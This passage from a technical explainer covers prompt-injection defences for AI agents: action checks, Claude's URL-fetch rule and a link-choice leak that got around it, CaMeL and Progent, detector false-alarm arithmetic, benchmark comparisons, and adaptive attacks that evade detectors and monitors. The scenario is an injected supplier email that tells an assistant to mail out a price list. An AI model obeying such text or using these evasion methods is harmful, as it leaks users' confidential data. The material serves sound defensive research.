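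Keeping secrets from the email assistant is harder, because it has to read confidential files to do its work. The company could add lines from the price list to the filter's list of secrets and check outgoing mail, including decoded attachments. But it would need to update the filter with every new edition of the price list, and the filter would also block the copy meant for the accountant.

### Checks on proposed actions

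When the assistant proposes to send an email, the application can compare the recipient and attachment with the user's request. AlignmentCheck does this with a language model, but ordinary code is enough in simple applications. For example, if the user presses a button marked "Summarise", the application can switch off outgoing mail until the summary is finished. A typed request needs interpretation, and this is safest before the assistant has read any email, when an attacker can't yet influence the result.

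Limits on recipients apply regardless of the request. The application might allow mail only to colleagues, or only to people in the user's address book. A rule that allows replies to anyone who has written to the user would let the price list go to the attacker, who has done so. An address book is better, as long as the assistant can't add entries to it, but it still fails if someone has broken into the real supplier's account.

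If the application asks the user to approve an irreversible action, code should generate the request from the actual tool call and show the real address and filename, because a model compromised by prompt injection may describe the action misleadingly.

People are weak at this task. Willison describes an Anthropic test in which 1,053 paid developers reviewed an agent's requests to run commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic's contractor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic published the result in support of auto mode, its automatic alternative, and people in a paid study may care less than people protecting their own files. But even if real users were three times as likely to refuse, most would still approve the dangerous command. Because the test involved frequent requests, it supports asking rarely more than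 never asking.

### Claude's rule on web addresses

An agent can leak data through the web addresses it opens, as the AI travel agent did, so Anthropic restricts which addresses Claude may open. According to a pre-July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude could open an address only if it had already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or in the results of an earlier search or fetch. An injected instruction to add the user's secrets to an address and open it would therefore fail even if Claude tried to follow it.

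The rule also allowed addresses from the developer's own tools, so a link in an email could qualify. Such an address can't contain the user's secret, because the attacker wrote it before Claude read the secret. If Claude opened it, the attacker would still learn that someone had processed the message.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that the rule had a gap, because Claude could also open links on pages it had fetched earlier (Willison, 2026). A website's owner can see which links a visitor opens, so a series of choices between links can convey information even though every address existed beforehand. Paul's test site obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic told him it had already found the problem internally, and then closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links from fetched pages.

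A cap on the number of fetches would have limited the loss. A choice among *n* links conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, so ten choices among 32 links convey at most 50 bits, or roughly ten letters. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can set such a cap, but there is none by default. They can also restrict Claude to a list of permitted sites. This is stronger because the attacker's site then receives nothing, unless the attacker can collect data through one of the permitted sites.

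The deterministic control failed in this case because its rule permitted more than its designers wanted, even though the code enforced that rule correctly every time. Anyone who found the gap could use it repeatedly until Anthropic changed the rule, which closed that route to everyone. A judge, by contrast, might refuse the first suspicious link and accept the tenth, and training it on this attack would make a repeat less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

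The repair also stops Claude from following a link from the first page of a manual to the second, even when the user would want it to. A judge might have allowed this, but the fixed rule applies to harmless and malicious pages alike.

### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, sets limits on a whole task, not just on single actions, before the agent reads anything untrusted. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A custom interpreter, written in ordinary code, runs the program. When the program needs something from an email, such as a date, a second model, which has no access to tools, extracts it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records before every tool call.

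If the user asks for a summary, the program reads the messages, summarises them and shows the result. It has no step that sends mail, and the supplier's email can't add one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AgentDojo results reported by CaMeL's designers. Under attack, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and none of the injections that CaMeL claims to prevent succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent also used nearly three times as many tokens. The designers demonstrated two ways to leak information indirectly despite CaMeL, one of them through errors that an attacker can trigger.

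Developers have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL. Progent, another system from 2025, can sit between an existing agent and its tools. It checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules, such as one that allows email only to certain addresses. The check is deterministic, but a language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them after reading tool outputs. In its creators' tests on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

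Narisetty and colleagues point out that most such results come from static attacks, which also made many detectors look strong before anyone tested them with adaptive ones. They propose tests in which the attacker knows the policy and tries to get around it, and they ran a first test of this kind on Progent. Their attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already approved, so that the model writing the rules would permit it.

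The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also wrote Progent's rules. The team used eight user tasks from each of three areas of AgentDojo, combined them with all the injections for that area, and repeated everything three times. The attack success rates below are per attempt, and the completion rates are for tasks under the standard attack.

| Area | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, Progent | Adaptive attacks succeeded, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
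|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was probably weak. On average it succeeded less often than the standard attack, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording persuaded the agent less often. They didn't try it on an undefended agent, so they can't separate Progent's strength from the attack's weakness. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded nearly twice as often as the standard one. They describe this rise of 1.8 percentage points as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than both deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3). The effect is small, and it points to the part of Progent that relies on a model's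 judgement.

Progent reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by two-fifths, a much larger loss than the 7 percentage points reported for CaMeL, and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The email and calendar results are the most discouraging for the email assistant, because Progent halved the number of completed tasks there without preventing any attacks. None had succeeded even without a defence. A larger model would probably write better rules, since Progent's creators used GPT-4o for this. The test covers only eight tasks per area, and Narisetty and colleagues call the results preliminary. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type.

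### Stopping the price list

How well these checks protect the price list depends on the user's request. The table compares a request to summarise the morning's messages with one to deal with them. In both cases, the injection is an instruction for the assistant to email the file to an address the user doesn't know.

| Check | "Summarise my messages" | "Deal with my messages" |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | Finds nothing harmful | Finds nothing harmful |
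| Leak filter on the answer | Misses it, because the file leaves by email | Misses it for the same reason |
| Leak filter on outgoing mail | Stops it if the price list is on the filter's list | Stops it, along with copies for real customers |
| Judge comparing the action with the request | Probably stops it | May accept it as a routine reply |
| Mail only to the address book | Stops it | Stops it, along with replies to new customers |
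| User's confirmation | Stops it if the user reads the question | Less reliable, because the request looks plausible |
| No outgoing mail in the task's plan | Stops it | Unavailable, because the task requires replies |

For a summary, switching off outgoing mail is easy and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The second request is much harder to protect. Narisetty and colleagues give the similar example of an agent that should add a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one, and they call such tasks the deepest open problem for this type of defence. The email has to influence the action, so a rule that ignores everything in emails would block the task. The usual answer is to ask the user, but people grant approvals too easily. A company can narrow the problem by letting the assistant send replies without attachments freely and having it ask only before sending a file to a new address.

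Checks on actions also miss an injection that only changes the summary, such as by giving a false account number for the supplier's next payment. A leak filter would probably miss it too, because an account number is normal in a message about an invoice. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from the system's aims. The company would have to catch the fraud outside the assistant, for example by phoning the supplier before paying into a new account.

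## False alarms, thresholds and what benchmark scores predict

An email assistant reads many harmless messages for every attack, so most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if the detector seldom makes a mistake. Suppose 1,000 of every million messages contain an injection, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 950 of the messages with injections and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so under 9% of its flags are correct.

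If a share *π* of all outputs contains an injection, and *d* and *f* are the detection rate and the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Detecting every injection would raise precision only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%, with detection still at 95%. One injection per thousand messages is probably also a high rate for an ordinary mailbox. At one per 100,000, only about one in a thousand of the original detector's flags would be right.

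False alarms add up over a task, as they do over the pieces of a long page. If a task has *k* harmless tool outputs and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, where *f* is the false-positive rate per output. For *f* = 1% and 20 outputs, this is about 18%, so a system that stops the task at any flag would stop nearly one harmless task in five. To stop only 1% of these tasks, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per output.

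A detector may flag every output from one tool because of how the output is formatted. The false alarms then affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but those tasks fail whenever the user tries them.

### Choosing a threshold

In the invented red-team results for the email assistant, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 cut the attack success rate from 12% to 4% but raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 2%. In a million outputs with 1,000 injections, the lower threshold would prevent 80 thefts and add about 18,000 false alarms, or about 225 for each theft prevented.

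If each false alarm takes up a minute of someone's time, preventing a theft takes under four hours of work, which is probably worth it. If one in 100,000 outputs contained an injection, preventing a theft would mean handling 22,500 false alarms, or 375 hours of work. The right threshold depends on how common attacks are in the application's own traffic, which a public benchmark can't measure.

Many published tests contain about as many attacks as harmless texts. On such a test, the detector with 95% detection and 1% false positives has an accuracy of 97%, and 99% of its flags are right. Accuracy is also a poor measure on real traffic, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% of the million outputs correctly. A more useful measure is the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate that the application can tolerate.

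Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, made this case early. They noted that a model provider who screens all traffic also screens ordinary chat, which rarely contains injections because users have little reason to attack themselves. They therefore compared detectors on a mix of chat requests and structured application inputs, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 9.4% of attacks, and the detector they trained caught 65.3%. In the million tool outputs, their detector would raise 653 correct flags and 999 false ones.

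One of the two detectors had an advantage because its developers trained it on one part of the benchmark and tested it on another. The benchmark also leaves out tool calls, so it can't show how well either would work inside an agent.

### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Liu tested whether benchmark scores predict a detector's behaviour inside an agent. AgentDojo supplies the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu's program made these calls without a language model and recorded the outputs in the form an agent would receive. This gave 339 outputs that were certain to be harmless. The program then planted AgentDojo's attacks in the simulated mailboxes and accounts, repeated the calls, and labelled any output that differed from the clean run as injected.

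τ-bench has no attacks of its own. Liu added attack instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which an outside seller could write on a real marketplace. Its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs, and the replays with attacks gave 584 injected ones. The third test was BIPIA, with 1,200 clean emails, tables and code answers and 2,435 versions with planted attacks.

The table shows false alarms for eight of the fifteen detectors at their default thresholds. "Ordinary text" means passages from emails, web pages and software documentation. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its harmless outputs.

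| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
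| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

A detector's results on ordinary text are a poor guide to its results on tool outputs. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but it blocked more than two-thirds of AgentDojo's tasks.

AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs on average. If errors were independent, PIGuard's false alarm rate of 29.5% per output would block about 70% of tasks of that length, but it blocked 60%. Some of the difference arises because tasks vary in length, and some probably because false alarms cluster within tasks.

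Even Horizon-Labs' result of no false alarms in 339 outputs is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9% (at 95% confidence). That rate would still block about 16% of tasks with 20 outputs. The real uncertainty is larger because the outputs come from just four simulated applications.

### Detection rankings that don't carry over

For the detection test, Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless items in the benchmark concerned.

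| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but ranked thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. People use such scores to choose detectors. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai compared nine open guardrails on BIPIA's email and table tasks in 2025 and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

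Liu measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of detectors in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, whose rankings agreed on roughly 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings by false-positive rate were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, or agreement on about five pairs in six.

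PIGuard's result on AgentDojo also shows that performance at a default threshold can be a poor guide to performance at a stricter one. At its default of 0.5, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the attacks but flagged 20.0% of harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold to bring false alarms down to 1%, detection fell to 2.1%, evidently because some harmless outputs score as high as almost any attack. AUROC barely reflects this weakness. PIGuard scored 0.83 and the judge built on Qwen scored 0.90, but at the same 1% false-positive rate the judge caught 57.4% of attacks.

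### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's training data explains its BIPIA score. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in that data, including 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half. Liu's main results use only attacks from the test half, none of which were in the data. But the attacks in both halves come from the same generator and are embedded in the same kinds of emails and tables. Including the training half would have raised PIGuard's score only from 95.1% to 97.9%, so its advantage didn't come from memorising particular attacks.

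PIGuard was trained on most of InjecAgent's attacks as short prompts, but this didn't help it find them in τ-bench's product names. It caught 52.1% of the outputs with those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs with attacks that weren't in its training data. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. Horizon-Labs, which trained on agent inputs, fits this pattern.

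Prismor's results suggest that the wording of the attacks also matters. Prismor was trained on prompts, and it caught most of AgentDojo's attacks, which openly address the model much as a direct injection does. It missed most of the attacks in product names and in BIPIA's emails.

Only PIGuard handled every kind of attack in BIPIA. In the hardest kind, the attacker tells the model to perform some unrelated task, and PIGuard caught 93% of these. Prompt Guard 1 came next with 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. A team that looked only at AgentDojo, where every attack is meant to make the agent act, would miss this gap.

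Changing the format of the outputs reduces false alarms but does little to improve detection. AgentDojo's records label each value with a field name. When Liu removed these names, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection. With the threshold set to give a 1% false-positive rate, it still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

Real tool outputs are messier than the outputs in either simulation, and Liu warns that the absolute numbers will differ in deployment. Liu chose the attacks and where they appear in τ-bench, and other choices could favour other detectors. The attacks are static, so an attacker who knows the detector would do better. Liu also set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test, which a real deployment can't do. The comparison leaves out closed commercial services.

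Liu states that Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper. Liu chose the hypotheses, reviewed all the work and takes full responsibility for it. An assistant can make mistakes that a single reviewer misses, but the scripts are public, so a team can check the results for any detector it is considering.

### The same attack in different views of a page

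A browser agent may read a web page as HTML source code, Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), an accessibility tree (the structured outline that browsers give to screen readers) or a screenshot, so the same page can produce different forms of input.

In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on injections that their automated red-teaming system had developed against web agents. They created 817 test cases by placing 79 injections into 31 recorded browser states. Each state contained everything the agent's model received at one step. They also tested the detectors on the injections alone and on 109 states with no injection. The table shows six of the detectors.

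| Detector | States with an injection flagged | Injections alone flagged | Clean states flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 32.2% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 89.5% | 55.7% | 98.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 22.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 3.4% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.3% | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.3% | 59.5% | 0.0% |

Llama Guard 4 detected most of the injections when tested on them alone but few inside a full browser state, so the surrounding text seems to have made them harder to detect. ProtectAI's detector flagged clean states more often than injected ones, so its flags were useless here. Prompt Guard 1 flagged 22.5% of the injected states but none of the injections when tested on them alone. All 817 cases come from only 31 states, so a few unusual pages could have caused most of those flags.

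Syros and colleagues note that all these methods report near-perfect results in their own evaluations. The test is small, but the results for the larger Prompt Guard 2 show that it fits a wider pattern. The rate for harmless web pages in the fourth row is calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Test | Harmless items flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, by Liu | 1% | 69.4% |
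| τ-bench, by Liu | 1% | 57.9% |
| BIPIA, by Liu | 1% | 10.4% |
| BrowseSafe's web pages | Under 1% | 22.1% |
| MUZZLE's browser states | 2.8% | 3.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit overrides, which are common in AgentDojo. Many of MUZZLE's injections instead present the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task.

### Wording, language and placement

BrowseSafe (Zhang et al.) also averages its detectors' results by attack type. Balanced accuracy was 84.9% for attacks with explicit commands, 77.1% for those written in the style of a business procedure and 74.6% for camouflaged ones. Detectors found injections more easily in hidden parts of a page than in its visible text, and injections in footers and table cells were the hardest to find.

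Attacks in languages other than English had the lowest balanced accuracy of the eleven attack types, at 76.0%, compared with 85.0% for attempts to extract the system prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages correctly allowed through. If both attack types were tested with the same harmless pages, the nine-point gap means that the share of attacks caught was about 18 percentage points lower for attacks in other languages. Zhang and colleagues infer that detectors rely heavily on features of English.

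They also retrained their own detector several times, each time leaving out part of the training data to test it on unfamiliar cases. Its F1 score was 0.905 in the standard test, 0.935 on unseen websites, 0.863 on unseen types of attack and 0.788 on unseen placements. As in Liu's results, the surroundings of an attack affected detection more than the attack itself.

Zhang and colleagues set the detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, but the published scores imply a rate of about 1.7% on the test pages. A threshold set on one group of pages may therefore not produce the intended rate even on similar pages.

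### BrowseSafe++ and its matched pages

For *BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. A browser agent made by Perplexity, where several of the researchers work, had encountered 32,187 of the injections on live websites. Each page comes in four views, and a language model checked that the injection was still present in all four.

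A small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, was trained on some of the pairs and tested on the others at two thresholds. The detection rates below are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

| View | Clean pages flagged, standard threshold | Attacks caught, standard threshold | Clean pages flagged, stricter threshold | Attacks caught, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 1.4% | 97.9% | 0.8% | 97.2% |
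| Markdown | 7.4% | 93.8% | 0.9% | 83.5% |
| Accessibility tree | 5.8% | 91.9% | 1.2% | 83.5% |

The stricter threshold lets through almost no additional attacks in HTML. In Markdown, it removes most of the false alarms but raises the share of attacks that get through from 6.2% to 16.5%.

General models given a detection prompt raised more false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacks in HTML but flagged 14.3% of clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4.0%. When the models saw Markdown instead of HTML, detection fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that redefine the agent's role, override the user's preferences or lure it with tools, but by only 4 points for commands to ignore earlier instructions.

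Screenshots lowered some models' scores much more than others'. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 78 on its best text view to 38 on screenshots, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell only from 83 to 79. An agent that works from screenshots therefore needs a detector tested on them.

BrowseSafe++ is more realistic than most tests, but its pages are not a random sample of the web. Each page had either been flagged by Perplexity's existing classifier or matched one of 25 text patterns. A page was then labeled as containing an injection if it received at least four of six votes from three large models. This leaves out attacks that all of these methods miss, so the detection rates are probably too high. The false-positive rates may also be too high, since the clean pages come from the same suspicious sources.

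The languages also differ from those in the earlier test. English appears in 89% of the injections but on only 78% of the pages. In about a quarter of the pairs, the page and the injection share no language. The usual mismatch is an English injection on a page in another language, whereas BrowseSafe's multilingual attacks use other languages in the injection.

A model's skill as a detector doesn't show how it will behave as an agent. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged it in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5.

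### The cost and benefit of one detector

Zhang and colleagues also measured how BrowseSafe-Guard affected an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The agent read a Markdown page in each of 1,024 tasks. The system replaced any flagged page with a notice. A program called BrowseSafe-Adapt started with the original injection and revised it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts.

| | Without detector | With detector |
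|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success rate within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success rate within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the agent completed 6.6 percentage points fewer tasks, so nearly every false alarm made a task fail. If attackers had reached one task in a thousand with the original injections, the detector would have prevented two or three successful attacks in 100,000 tasks and made about 6,600 harmless tasks fail. A threshold that flagged fewer pages would greatly improve that ratio. Stopping an attack also matters more if it would have emptied a bank account than if it would have changed the wording of an answer.

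The detector mainly delayed a persistent attacker. It blocked 94.5% of the original injections, but 848 of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded were on pages it had let through.

### Setting a detector on the agent's own traffic

A team choosing a detector for the email assistant can start by recording the tool outputs from a few thousand ordinary tasks, in exactly the form the detector will receive. Someone then has to check the highest-scoring outputs for real injections. If one output in a thousand contains an injection, 10,000 outputs contain about ten, and a threshold for 0.1% false positives also depends on only about ten outputs. If the team mistakes the injections for harmless text, it will set the threshold too high.

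The team should then decide how many harmless tasks it can accept losing, because users notice failed tasks more than individual flags. It can set each candidate's threshold on half of the recorded tasks and count the blocked tasks in the other half, which avoids assuming that flags are independent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that systems which handle flags efficiently could accept a false-positive rate of 5% or even 10%. If a flag only triggers a second check, for example, the acceptable rate depends on the resources those checks use, and the team should count the tasks that the whole cascade blocks.

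To build the attack set, the team can plant injections in copies of the recorded outputs, wherever an outsider could write, such as message bodies, subject lines and calendar invitations. The set should include the supplier's polite request, instructions that only change the summary, and attacks in every language that appears in the mailbox. If a detector's training data is public, the team should search it for these attacks and for outputs of the same form, since PIGuard's advantage on BIPIA didn't depend on exact copies. Detection rates for each kind of attack, all measured at the chosen level of blocked tasks, are more useful than an average, which can hide a kind that the detector almost never catches.

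The team can then run the winning detector for a few weeks without blocking anything, to check whether live traffic produces the expected number of flags. It should repeat the measurement whenever a tool's output format changes, since removing field names alone cut PIGuard's false alarms by two-thirds. It should also update the attacks used in testing, since the mix of attacks changes over time. In BrowseSafe++, the share of injections aimed at redefining the agent's role rose from 21% in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026.

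## How detectors fare against attackers who adapt

Most of the detection rates so far come from static attacks, which are written without regard to the detector being tested. A real attacker can change a message that fails. Suppose a detector catches 99 of 100 known ways to ask the email assistant for the price list. An attacker who finds the hundredth can send it to every company that uses the detector, and the detector will miss it every time.

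A model can resist almost all static attacks and still fail against most attacks that adapt. In its developers' tests, only 2% of AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model with a program that revised its attacks, and the program found a working attack in 96% of the paper's scenarios.

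### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores each one by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method before proposing more. A person goes through the same steps when rewording a message that nearly worked. A program can have a language model write the new versions, or train an attacking model to produce more of the kinds of text that succeed.

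Scoring each attempt is the hard part of an automated search for attacks. If the only result is success or failure, the program can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and the search is little better than guessing. A tester's access to the system therefore matters a great deal.

A tester who has the model weights can calculate how each small change to a text would affect the output of the detector and of the agent's model, without sending anything to the live system. A tester who gets only scores can't calculate this but can still see progress. If a change lowers a message's injection score from 0.98 to 0.70, the detector may still block the message, but the tester knows the change helped. A tester who sees only the system's answers learns whether a message got through and what the agent did next, and so can judge progress only from the agent's behaviour, such as opening the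 price list before stopping.

Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues do the same, and they test whether anyone can break a defence at all, without measuring how hard it is.

### Attacks that use the weights

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences against an attacker with full access to the model weights. The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent and agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The attack added a string of tokens to each injected instruction and adjusted the string until the agent was likely to obey. When the defence was a detector, the string also had to make it classify the text as harmless.

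ProtectAI's second detector caught 61% of the original attacks, but after the program optimised the strings, it caught 1% of the attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent. The share caught by a judge built on Vicuna fell from 34% to zero. Another detector flagged text to which a language model assigned a low probability. It caught 65% of ordinary optimised strings, which look like gibberish, but only 1% of strings that the program had also optimised to read naturally.

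The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. The original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time against the Llama agent with no defence, which means much of the increase for that agent comes from the fact that the optimised strings manipulate the agent better, not from weaknesses in the defences. One comparison isolates the effect of adapting to a defence. Against the improbable-text filter on the Vicuna agent, strings optimised without regard to the filter succeeded 24% of the time, and strings adapted to it succeeded 76% of the time.

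An attacker may well have full access to the detector but none to the agent, because anyone can download ProtectAI's detector, PIGuard or Prompt Guard, while few attackers have the weights of a commercial agent's model. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence on its own, and note that a combination might do better.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve defences in a paper published at USENIX Security 2026. Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the tool output. Three train the model to resist attacks, four are detectors, and two, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on a check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The developers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95%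 of the time against each of the six defences that rely on prompts or training.

The team tested the detectors and MELON with an automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed eight new attack texts at a time, based on earlier attempts and their results, and a separate critic model rated progress from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows the results for an agent that also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is one standard AgentDojo template. The median covers only scenarios where the search succeeded.

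| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Search success within 800 queries | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors' small gains would remain at a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate. Many of the successful texts looked like routine business notes and contained no open attempt to override anything, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of normal mail.

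The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of detector. With no defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack every time, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, close to its rate against Gemini with PIGuard. Someone who ran only the static test would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no guardrail. When PIGuard was added to GPT-5 Mini, the search still succeeded in 49% of scenarios.

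These are models from 2025, but the newer detector in BrowseSafe++ also did little more than delay a persistent attacker.

### DataSentinel and MELON

DataSentinel checks whether a text disrupts a small test task. Nasr and colleagues attacked it with a model trained through reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for writing texts that scored well. The defended system had one job, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker tried to make it sort spam instead without being detected. The attack evaded DataSentinel in every case, and the system then did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

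At first the system refused the attacking model's simple attempts. Midway through training, the model found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved on them. A test that stopped before then would have given DataSentinel an excellent result, much as short tests made the chatbot defences that Deep and colleagues studied look better than they were.

MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. When the attacker knew nothing about MELON, the search still succeeded in 76% of scenarios on a Llama 3.3 agent, because it happened to find texts that triggered the harmful call only in the original run. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked. Secrecy therefore gave some protection, but MELON's developers have published a paper describing it, so attackers can learn how it works.

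Nasr and colleagues did not test designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Attacks on these designs were certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios, so testing them would have been uninformative. The output filter that withstood 500 rounds of attack in Deep and colleagues' experiment was also ordinary code with a narrow function.

### People against programs

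The team also held an online competition with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants wrote text for the organisers to place in an agent's tool output, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They didn't know which defence, if any, was in use. They produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors and 69 against MELON.

People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). This comparison favours the people, because up to about 500 of them worked on a scenario and the search had a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A program is therefore roughly as good as a strong individual, but a defence that withstands one automated run may still fail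 when many people attack it.

The competition's success rates per submission are much harder to interpret. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with Prompt Guard. A detector that can only block text shouldn't help the attacker, so the difference probably arose because different people tried the two versions or put in different amounts of effort. Participants also earned more points for shorter attacks, so they had a reason to resubmit trimmed versions of attacks that had already worked.

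### Static and adaptive attacks compared

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested the same defences against static and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the highest attack success rate against each defence, averaged over seven defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points.

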